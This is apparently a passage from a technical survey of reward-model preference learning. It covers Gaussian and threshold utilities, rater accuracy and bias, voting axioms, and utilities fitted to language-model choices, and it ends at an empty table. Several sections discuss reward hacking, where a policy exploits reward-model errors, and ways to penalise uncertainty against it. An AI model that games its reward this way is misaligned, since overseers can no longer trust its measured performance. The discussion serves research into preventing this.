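In the paper's convergence theorem, $r$ and $\log s$ are smooth functions of $d$ fixed features. With a suitably flexible fit, their combined error shrinks at the rate $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha$ measures smoothness and $n$ is the smaller of the number of comparisons and the number of labelled responses. This matches the best possible rate for estimating a smooth function in general.

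The rate depends heavily on $d$, since halving the error takes $2^{2+d/\alpha}$ times as much data. With $\alpha = 2$, that is a factor of 5.7 for one feature and 128 for ten. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the experiments passes 3,072 features to its output layers, which makes the factor a number with more than 400 digits. The theorem shows that the estimates converge, but it cannot explain why a network of that size would learn from a few thousand examples.

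It also doesn't show that comparisons help. The proof's lower bound on the loss from wrong estimates comes entirely from the threshold labels, so the same argument would work without comparisons.

In simulations where the labels came from the simulated raters' utilities, the two-threshold model recovered both the means and the standard deviations. It outperformed the plain Gaussian model even with up to 40% of the labels randomly changed.

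### Results on preference data

The real data came from four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair: MultiPref (about 8,000 pairs), HelpSteer2 (9,000), HelpSteer3 (20,000) and PersonalLLM (40,000). PersonalLLM's "annotators" are ten reward models, so its disagreements are between models rather than people.

The team discarded every pair on which raters split exactly 50-50, even though these splits are the case that motivates the method. Discarding them also makes raters appear to agree more than they do. If four raters each prefer a response with probability 60%, removing the two-against-two splits raises the average share who prefer it from 60% to 65%.

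The three baselines were Bradley-Terry trained on the shares, Bradley-Terry trained on the majority's choice, and a Gaussian model without threshold labels. The labels for the two-threshold models came from the reward model Skywork or from one of two language models acting as judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives percent accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark.

| Llama model and training data | Bradley-Terry, shares | Bradley-Terry, majority | Gaussian | Thresholds, Skywork | Thresholds, Pro | Thresholds, Flash |
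|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |

The best two-threshold model beat the best baseline in all six rows, by 0.4 to 8.4 points. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the gains were 0 to 1.4 points. Adding a variance without the threshold labels did not reliably help, since the Gaussian model beat Bradley-Terry trained on shares in only three of the six rows. Using half the threshold labels kept most of the improvement.

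The team then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve the outputs of a small Llama model. In best-of-N selection, a reward model picks one of up to 64 candidate responses to each of 500 prompts. In PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the reward model's scores train the policy. Two-threshold models scored highest in best-of-N, and the policies trained on them stayed stable throughout PPO. The policies trained on the plain Gaussian model and on majority-vote Bradley-Terry soon got worse. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. However, another reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the final outputs, so these results measure agreement with UltraRM and not with people.

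### An imported scale

The theory assumes that the threshold labels and the comparisons reflect the same people's utilities, but in the experiments they did not. The team scored each response once, with Skywork or a DeepSeek judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The unit of utility is therefore the spread of one judge's scores over one set of responses, and it would change with a different judge.

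The judge's scores may also reflect priorities that differ from the raters'. The DeepSeek score weights following instructions and factual correctness at 25% each, completeness at 20%, and clarity, conciseness and safety at 10% each. The researchers chose these weights without support from the raters' comparisons. If the raters give conciseness more weight than the score does, the two parts of the training data will push the means in different directions.

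This conflict can inflate the variances. Suppose the labels imply that one response is 2 units better than another, but only 55% of raters prefer it. The model can fit both only if the utility difference has a standard deviation of about 16. A developer would mistake this for deep disagreement among raters, though it comes from disagreement between the raters and the judge.

A fixed score also doesn't measure how much people's opinions vary. The judge gives each response one fixed place below, between or above the thresholds. If the network could predict the judge's score perfectly, training on these labels would push every standard deviation towards zero, for the roast as well as for the conventional toast. The labels can support a larger standard deviation only where the network predicts the judge's score poorly.

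The gains in accuracy may also have a simpler explanation. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model in the table, so its labels pass on some of what a stronger reward model has learned, information the baselines did not have. A fairer test would also train the Bradley-Terry model on Skywork's scores. The labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash are better evidence for the method, because that judge scores only 81.7%, and the 8B model trained on its labels and MultiPref reached 83.1%, ahead of both the judge and the baselines. That result shows that combining two sources of information is useful, but it does not show that the estimated variances are right.

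*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) similarly takes its scale from an existing reward model. It learns a distribution of rewards from that model's scores, after removing the roughly 25% of pairs where the scores contradict the human label. The resulting distribution describes the reward model's scores more than the differences between raters.

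Raters' response times might supply the scale. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. Only the product of the boundary and the utility gap can be determined from choices alone. Someone with half the gap and twice the boundary makes the same choices but takes four times as long on average, so response times separate the two. The approach needs clean timing data, and the times recorded in MultiPref did not help ResponseRank.

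### Averaging a logistic, or predicting a rating

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, get a variance for each response from ordinary comparisons, without extra labels. They draw each reward from a Gaussian distribution and average the Bradley-Terry probability over the draws:

$$p = \int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(z;\ \mu_1 - \mu_2,\ \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\right)dz.$$

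The logistic function $\sigma(z)$ adds noise of a fixed size, which fixes the scale of the rewards, but many combinations of mean gap and variance still give the same preference probability. A 70% preference could mean a gap of 0.85 with no variance, or a gap of about 1.4 with a standard deviation of 2 for the difference. Training reduces the variance when the network gives the chosen response the higher mean, and increases it when the rejected response has the higher mean. The variance therefore grows where the means fit the rankings badly, whether because of disagreement, mislabelling or a feature that the network doesn't capture.

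For reinforcement learning, the method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the mean. The penalty is not based on the variance alone but on how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, measured by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-\Delta^2/(4v)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two means and $v$ is the sum of the two variances.

Under this measure, the penalty oddly increases an outlier's lead, even if its high score is an error. Suppose most responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another response like them has an overlap of 1, while an outlier with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.14. With the team's penalty weight of 10, the outlier's lead grows from 4 to 12.6.

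The method nevertheless did well in the team's PPO test, where GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate peaked at 54.7%, against 49.1% with Bradley-Terry and 50.3% with the best ensemble of five reward models. It also peaked later in training. Penalising the standard deviation directly worked less well. Since the overlap penalty also favours high means, the result is weak evidence that avoiding uncertain responses caused the improvement.

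A test with flipped training labels has a similar problem. The average overlap rose as the team flipped more labels, peaked when half were wrong, and then fell. Contradictory labels also push the means together, which increases the overlap even if no variance changes.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the Gaussian with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for those digits. The probability of preferring one response to another is the probability that its rating is strictly higher. This can represent divided opinion, such as half the people rating a roast 2 and half rating it 8, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean would put the most weight near 5.

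But the treatment of ties distorts what the model learns when raters split 50-50. If the model predicts that both responses always get a 5, neither ever scores strictly higher, so it assigns zero probability to whichever response the rater chose. If it predicts that one always gets a 5 and the other gets a 1 or a 9 with equal chance, each wins half the time, which matches the split exactly. The loss is therefore lower when the model treats one response as divisive than when it treats both as equally good, regardless of which is true.

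Comparisons alone do not give the digits an absolute meaning either, so the paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which steer ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. For general data, an AI system produced the labels, with simple manual correction. These labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tasks with checkable answers from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. On role-play data with more careful human labels, the overall score rose from 64.3 to 65.4. Bradley-Terry scored 63.5 on the role-play data, and 64.2 with a margin in its loss, so adding the margin removed most of the advantage that the ordinal model had without labels.

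### Disagreement and ignorance

A reward can be uncertain because raters disagree or because the reward model has too little data. Thousands of raters may have judged roasts like C, so the reward model's estimate of the mean is accurate and the remaining variance comes from disagreement between raters. A toast written as a legal contract may be unlike anything in the training data, so the reward model's estimate might be inaccurate even if raters would agree completely. More data would reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first.

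*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating uncertainty. It describes networks that output a mean and a variance as capturing noise in preferences, and ensembles and Bayesian methods as capturing uncertainty from limited data. An ensemble estimates this uncertainty from how far the scores of several trained reward models differ, so it can miss errors that all the models share.

Uncertainty about a response's true reward is a good reason to penalise its estimated reward, because a policy that searches for high scores will find responses whose scores are too high by mistake. If ten responses are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.5 on average. When some estimates are less certain than others, the search tends to pick responses with the less certain estimates.

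Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from a worst case. An imagined adversary may change the distribution of a reward to lower its average, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. For a Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the worst case is

$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

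According to the paper, the variance is useful here only if it tracks uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The paper also derives an optimistic version that adds the same term instead of subtracting it, so the mathematics alone is not a reason to prefer caution.

Applying the penalty also requires a known unit of utility. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 gets 1.75, and one with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.5 gets 0.25. If we divide all the means and standard deviations by 5, the Gaussian model predicts the same choices, but the values become 0.39 and 0.41, so the second response now ranks higher. Dividing $\beta$ by 5 as well would restore the original order, but the developer cannot learn from comparisons that this is needed.

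The case for a penalty is different when the variance reflects disagreement between people. Suppose we know that a roast has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while a conventional toast has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each by its tenth percentile gives −1.8 for the roast and −1.3 for the conventional toast, so the penalty selects the conventional toast even though people like it less on average. A developer might accept this to protect those who would hate the roast, but they would then be deciding how to weigh different people's preferences rather than correcting for an unreliable estimate.

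*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using the spread of an ensemble and the spread of annotators' ratings, but discounts the reward for both. It assumes that a reward's error is bounded by a function of its uncertainty. This is plausible for the ensemble's spread, but annotators can disagree widely about a response even when their average rating is accurate.

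In the two-threshold experiments, the team applied a penalty of this kind by scoring each response using a low percentile of its estimated distribution instead of its mean. This improved best-of-N selection, as measured by UltraRM. The estimated variance reflects both human disagreement and how poorly the network predicts an AI judge, so the improvement may have come from avoiding responses on which its predictions were poor. The team could test this by penalising an ensemble's spread and the annotators' disagreement separately, and having people judge the selected responses.

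## Raters who differ in values, reliability or bias

Suppose most raters choose the shorter of two answers, but one chooses the longer. That rater may want more detail, may have misread an answer, or may reward length without meaning to. The dataset contains the same choice in each case. A developer should respect a difference in values, discount a mistake and correct for a bias, but fitting a single utility means modeling all three as noise.

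### What pooling does to strong preferences

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, while 40% prefer B by 5 units. B's average utility is 1.4 higher. If all raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and Bradley-Terry puts it 0.41 ahead. If instead the majority prefers A by 5 and the minority prefers B by 1, A's average utility is 2.6 higher, but every rater makes the same choices.

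Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons made by raters with different preferences. Their example is an assistant for college applicants that learns from user feedback. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, even though poorer users need that information to work out how to pay for college.

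If raters' choices are noisy, the strength of their preferences does affect the data. With independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 on each utility, the majority in the original example would pick A 76.0% of the time and the minority would almost always pick B. A's overall share would fall to 45.6%, so B would come out ahead. But the developer would see the same share if 45.6% of raters always chose A and the rest always chose B, however strong their preferences. The effect of strength is also limited, because someone who prefers B by 50 units makes almost the same choices as someone who prefers it by 5. Choices reveal strength only relative to a rater's own noise.

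### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if developers sample pairs uniformly, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, even when the raters disagree. The result still holds when training penalizes large utilities. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an item one point for every item a voter ranks below it.

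One of their examples has three answers and three groups of raters who always choose what they prefer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Answer A has the highest average utility, and a majority of raters prefers it to each of the others. Bradley-Terry nevertheless ranks B first, because raters prefer B to C 90% of the time. Without C, A would rank first. Developers can therefore change which answer ranks first by changing which other answers they include in the comparison.

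The theorem covers only the logistic loss, but a Gaussian fit also puts B first here. The Bradley-Terry and Gaussian fits can disagree in close cases. If 79.5% of raters preferred B to C instead of 90%, Bradley-Terry would put A narrowly ahead, while the Gaussian fit would still put B first because it gives lopsided results more weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's win rate is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. The 60% who love A would raise its win rate just as much if they valued it at 4 instead of 10. This stops a few people with extreme preferences from dominating, which can be good but is bad in the Pell Grant example. As with ordinary noise, answers are ranked correctly by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers, but a divisive answer such as A violates this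 condition.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If a quarter of the raters who like A best falsely rank C above B, B's win rate drops to 57.5% and A comes first.

The team tested pooling on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data for the opposite objective, so that a model could not infer the objective from the prompt. They then tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for one trained on both. Scoring responses by a low percentile of a fitted utility distribution reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions.

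### Which voting axioms the fit satisfies

If a fitted utility works like an election result, we can judge it by the standards that social choice theory applies to voting rules. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) does this for maximum likelihood in a class of random utility models that includes Bradley-Terry and the equal-variance Thurstone model.

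| Axiom | Requirement | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other item, A's utility is at least as high as B's | Yes |
| Monotonicity | An extra win for A over B never lowers A, or raises B, relative to any other item | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities on all pairs form a ranking, the fit gives that ranking | No |
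| Separability | If two datasets each put A above B, so does the combined dataset | No |

The proof of Pareto efficiency is short. If the fit put B above A, swapping their utilities would make the data more probable, so the fit could not have maximized the likelihood. Monotonicity is much harder to prove, because one extra comparison can change every item's utility.

In the table of three answers above, the majorities rank A, B, C but the fit puts B first, which violates majority consistency. To see how common this is, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled datasets of three items whose majorities form a ranking. Thurstone's model got the ranking wrong in 17.8% of them and Bradley-Terry in 16.6%.

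Failures of separability matter when a developer merges data from different populations. Suppose raters in one country prefer A to C by 6 to 4 and C to B by 100 to 1. Raters in another prefer A to C by the same margin and B to A by 100 to 1. A model fitted to either country's data ranks A above C, but a model fitted to the combined data ranks C first and A last, because the near-unanimous results outweigh the direct comparisons of A and C. Under Thurstone's model, such reversals occur in about 1.5% of randomly drawn pairs of three-item datasets.

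Noothigattu and colleagues do not consider these failures pathological, since the model lets a strong preference override a weak one. But a preference counts as "strong" here when nearly everyone shares it, even if they don't care much about it.

Even Pareto efficiency can fail when a reward model computes utilities from shared features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are linear in the features, under a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley-Terry and Gaussian ones. Two items' utilities can no longer be swapped without affecting other items, because changing a weight can change every item's score.

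The core of the proof uses three answers, scored for detail and warmth: A is (2, 1), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 0). Sixty percent of raters value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% dislike detail and ignore warmth, so they rank them C, B, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%, so the fitted scores are evenly spaced. A linear reward can produce that spacing only if it gives warmth zero weight. A new answer, D, at (−0.5, 1), is slightly less detailed than C but warmer. Every rater prefers D to C, yet the reward model scores D lower. The full proof adds near-copies of the three answers so that the reward model contradicts a unanimous preference in the training data.

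Ge and colleagues write that the earlier failures of majority consistency depend strongly on comparing some pairs more often than others. The table of three answers is a counterexample, because the raters in it compare every pair equally often.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the Pareto failure can also occur with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. For linear rewards, it shows that comparisons of equal length spread evenly over all directions in feature space restore Pareto efficiency under suitable assumptions, although majority consistency can still fail. The paper uses written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as its "voters" because large groups of human raters seldom agree unanimously.

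Another approach is to change the training objective. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, penalise a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it contradicts. On real preference data with labels from individual annotators, this produced 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

### One accuracy parameter per rater

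Sometimes raters disagree about a question that has a right answer, such as which of two texts is harder to read. It then makes sense to give better raters more weight. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, keep one mean utility per item but divide each rater's noise by an accuracy $\gamma_r$. With Gaussian noise,

$$P(\text{rater } r \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma_r(\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

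On a pair one unit apart, a rater with $\gamma = 2$ picks the better item 92.1% of the time, and one with $\gamma = 0.5$ picks it 63.8% of the time.

Nobody has to tell the model which raters are accurate, because accurate raters agree with each other more often. Let $p_r$ be rater $r$'s chance of picking the better item, and let $a_r = 2p_r - 1$. If errors are independent, raters $r$ and $s$ agree with probability $(1 + a_r a_s)/2$, so their rate of agreement reveals the product $a_r a_s$. Three raters give three products, and

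$$a_1^2 = \frac{(a_1 a_2)(a_1 a_3)}{a_2 a_3}.$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree 85.5% of the time, and each agrees with rater 3 61.6% of the time. The products $a_1a_2$, $a_1a_3$ and $a_2a_3$ are then 0.71, 0.23 and 0.23, so $a_1$ is 0.84 and rater 1 is right 92% of the time. By the same calculation, rater 3 is right 64% of the time.

The equation gives only the square of $a_1$, and three raters who were all systematically wrong would agree just as often. In the full model, reversing the sign of every accuracy and every utility reverses the ranking but leaves the likelihood unchanged. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that most raters are trustworthy. Given that assumption, a negative accuracy identifies a rater who tends to reverse the true order, and the model can still learn from that rater's choices by reversing them. In one simulation where a third of the raters tended to reverse the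 true order, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.93 for the accuracy model with Gumbel noise and 0.49 for ordinary Bradley-Terry.

On close pairs, the information in a comparison is proportional to $\gamma^2$, so one comparison by the more accurate rater above is worth 16 by the less accurate one. If half the comparisons come from each kind of rater, weighting them equally takes about 36% more data than modelling accuracy to reach the same precision. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that modelling accuracy gives strictly more precise utilities whenever accuracies differ. The two sets of estimates need a common unit before their precision can be compared, for example by setting the average accuracy to 1. Otherwise a fit can seem more precise only because its utilities are smaller.

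The gains on real data are modest. Xie and colleagues used 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged the reading difficulty of 490 texts. Accounting for rater accuracy raised the rank correlation with the known reading levels from 0.338 to 0.368 for Thurstone's model, and from 0.340 to 0.375 for Bradley-Terry. Each person made only about 20 comparisons on average, too few to measure anyone's accuracy well.

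### When a minority looks unreliable

Xie and colleagues assume that disagreement reflects differences in expertise rather than "fundamental subjective preferences", and they leave polarised experts to future work. The assumption is reasonable for reading difficulty, but applying the model to values can suppress a minority's views.

Suppose half the pairs differ only in accuracy and half only in length. All raters prefer accurate answers, but 70% prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. Every rater follows their own preference 92% of the time. The fitted utilities follow the majority, so the minority agrees with them on 92% of the accuracy pairs and 8% of the length pairs, or 50% overall. The model therefore sets these raters' accuracy parameter to zero, the value for someone tossing a coin, and their judgments have no effect on the fitted utilities, including their judgments about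 which answers are accurate. With equal weighting, the short answer wins 67% of the length pairs, which reflects the disagreement among raters. With estimated rater accuracies, its utility lead corresponds to a 92% win rate.

If the two groups disagreed on every pair, the minority's accuracy would be negative, and the model would count each minority vote for a long answer as evidence for the short one.

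*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same risk when judges differ in expertise. A coding expert and two generalists compare a correct but terse answer, A, with a polished answer that has a fatal bug, B. The expert prefers A and the generalists prefer B. Pooling their judgments gives A a 30.6% chance of winning, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. An accuracy parameter can't describe this panel, because the expert responds as strongly as the generalists to the criteria all three share but differs from them on a specific criterion.

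Their model, which uses logistic noise, adds a term for such patterns. Judge $k$'s utility for item $i$ is

$$S_{ki} = \gamma_k\,\mu_i + \sum_{\ell} U_{k\ell} V_{i\ell},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the consensus utility, $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sensitivity to the consensus, and the sum describes structured disagreement. In the example, all three judges have a sensitivity of 1, and the expert's preference for A appears in the sum. Estimating this requires knowing who made each comparison, and normally enough comparisons from each judge to link all the items. The consensus still ranks B first, so the developer has to decide whether the expert should prevail.

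### A bias that everyone shares

Comparing raters with each other cannot expose a bias that they all share. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study language models that compare answers and tend to reward elaboration. Let $q_i$ be the quality of answer $i$, let $x_i$ be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let $c$ be the judge's bonus for elaboration. In Thurstone's model with unit Gaussian noise,

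$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j + c(x_i - x_j)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(q_i + c x_i) - (q_j + c x_j)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary Thurstone model with utilities $q_i + c x_i$, so the fit recovers quality plus bias. Suppose a terse answer has quality 1, an elaborate one has quality 0.5, and the judge's bias adds 1 to the elaborate answer's utility. The judge then picks the elaborate answer 63.8% of the time, and the fit scores it 0.5 higher than the terse one. More comparisons make the estimate of this gap more precise but don't correct the error.

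We can't estimate $c$ by adding it to the fitted model, because we can add any number $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract it from $c$ without changing any probability. The judge above might have no bias, and the elaborate answer might have a quality of 1.5.

Xu and colleagues tested this by fixing $c$ at different values, refitting the qualities each time, and measuring how much the log-likelihood changed. They used a logistic version of the model, four open judge models, and sets of up to 80 answers. The log-likelihood was flat to four decimal places in all 48 tests, and increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold made no difference.

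Software will still report a value for $c$ if the model includes a prior distribution. The fit then treats as bias whatever part of the fitted utility varies with elaboration, which assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated. In one set of experiments, researchers made this assumption true by adding empty elaboration to answers at random. They measured how many of the five best answers out of 30 the fit found. For five biased judges, the correction raised this share by 20 to 32 percentage points, from 50% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only two of the five judges had enough data for the gain to be statistically significant. Most of the stronger judges found all five of the best answers without a correction.

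On real summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, the same correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction became harmful when the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded a threshold, which was between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the set-up.

### Designs that separate quality from bias

To identify the bias, Xu and colleagues write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and require both to have the same quality. Quality then cancels when a judge compares the two, and the judge chooses the elaborate version with probability $\Phi(c/\sqrt{2})$, where $c$ is the judge's bonus for elaboration. A judge who chooses it 76.0% of the time has a bonus of 1. Changing $c$ by up to 1 in either direction altered the log-likelihood by 10.8 for 8 pieces of content and by 172.7 for 40, so extra data now helped. The design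 assumes that the elaboration adds nothing of value.

A developer who cannot rewrite the answers can use a small set of trusted comparisons to decide whether to apply the correction. The correction passes this check if the corrected scores agree with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed in 6,000 trials at each sample size. Those trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Even with 40 trusted comparisons, only 59% of the useful corrections passed.

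### Human raters

The sizes of these biases are specific to the language models tested, but the algebra applies to any rater, including a person. Much of the lawyers' preference for the better outputs in *JudgmentBench* was associated with length, but we cannot tell from their comparisons alone how much of this was bias rather than a sound preference for fuller legal work.

A reward model has the same problem, although the proof does not apply to it directly because it has no free quality parameter for each answer. If the network can use length to predict quality, it can also learn the raters' bonus for length. Separating that bonus from quality requires an assumption about how quality depends on length.

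Human raters may also differ in how much they reward length. If two equally careful raters give bonuses of $c_1$ and $c_2$, their separate fits recover $q_i + c_1 x_i$ and $q_i + c_2 x_i$. A developer who records rater identities can subtract one fit from the other to find $c_1 - c_2$, which shows who rewards length more. The developer cannot tell from the data whether that person is biased or wants more detail. Having raters compare terse and elaborate versions would measure each person's bonus, but someone would still have to decide how much the extra words are worth to a reader.

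## Gaussian utilities fitted to the choices of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model, which uses Gaussian utilities, to the choices of 23 language models and concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Later studies report some patterns of choice that would refute every Gaussian model and others that would refute only the equal-variance version.

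### Choosing between states of the world

The team compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each prompt ten times. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had been compared few times so far. The team then fitted the unequal-variance Thurstone model, with a mean and variance for each outcome.

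The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Preference cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, translating the questions, adding typos, relabelling the options or putting software logs before the question had little effect on the estimated means.

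Models sometimes gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in such cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns these answers into a 50-50 split, and it helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better.

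The team also tested whether utilities fitted to forced choices predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The paper concludes that models have "genuine internal utilities" and that some of these are alarming. It estimates that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

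The accuracy figures barely test the Gaussian assumption, because they count only whether the fitted model predicts the more frequent choice. A prediction of 51% scores the same as one of 99%, so any method that ranked the outcomes correctly would do equally well. Accuracy also rises when the language model becomes more decisive. If it chooses one outcome 55% of the time, that outcome will be the majority choice among 20 answers only about 67% of the time (counting ties as half), so even perfect utilities would often be scored as wrong.

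The exchange rates come from fitting the utility of $N$ lives in a country as $a\ln N + b$. If $a$ is 0.2 for two countries and the first country's $b$ is 0.46 higher, one life in the first is worth ten in the second. With unit-variance noise, a model with these utilities would choose one life in the first country over one in the second only 63% of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a mild preference between countries combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives.

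Other researchers soon adopted the method. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes its influence on studies of advice, refusals and honesty. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) collected all 10,296 comparisons among 144 scenarios and measured coherence by the accuracy of the fit. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gave all 500 items the same variance, a stronger assumption that is easier to refute.

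### Three forms of transitivity

Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half. Three conditions put increasingly strict limits on $p_{AC}$:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires $p_{AC} \ge \tfrac12$.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires $p_{AC} \ge \min(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires $p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$.

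The equal-variance Thurstone model and Bradley-Terry both imply the strong form. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so it is at least as large as either. Since each model applies the same increasing link function to every pair, $p_{AC}$ is at least as large as the other two probabilities.

A Gaussian model with unequal variances can violate strong transitivity. In the wedding toast example, raters choose D over A 92.1% of the time and split 50-50 between A and the roast, C. Strong transitivity would require them to choose D over C at least 92.1% of the time, but they do so only 73.6% of the time because opinions of the roast vary widely.

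Every Gaussian model does imply the moderate form, whatever its covariances, as He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, show. Let $z_{AB} = (\mu_A - \mu_B)/s_{AB}$, where $s_{AB}$ is the standard deviation of the utility difference. Standard deviations obey the triangle inequality, so $s_{AC} \le s_{AB} + s_{BC}$ and

$$z_{AC} = \frac{(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_B - \mu_C)}{s_{AC}} \ \ge\ \frac{s_{AB}\,z_{AB} + s_{BC}\,z_{BC}}{s_{AB} + s_{BC}}.$$

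The right-hand side is a weighted average of $z_{AB}$ and $z_{BC}$, so it is at least as large as the smaller of them. The moderate and weak forms follow.

A random utility model that isn't Gaussian can break all three conditions. Suppose each judgment draws one of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B with equal probability. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. In any mixture of rankings, $p_{AC}$ must still be at least $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - 1$, because every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. The table applies these limits when A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time.

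| A beats C | Strictest form that holds | Models that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
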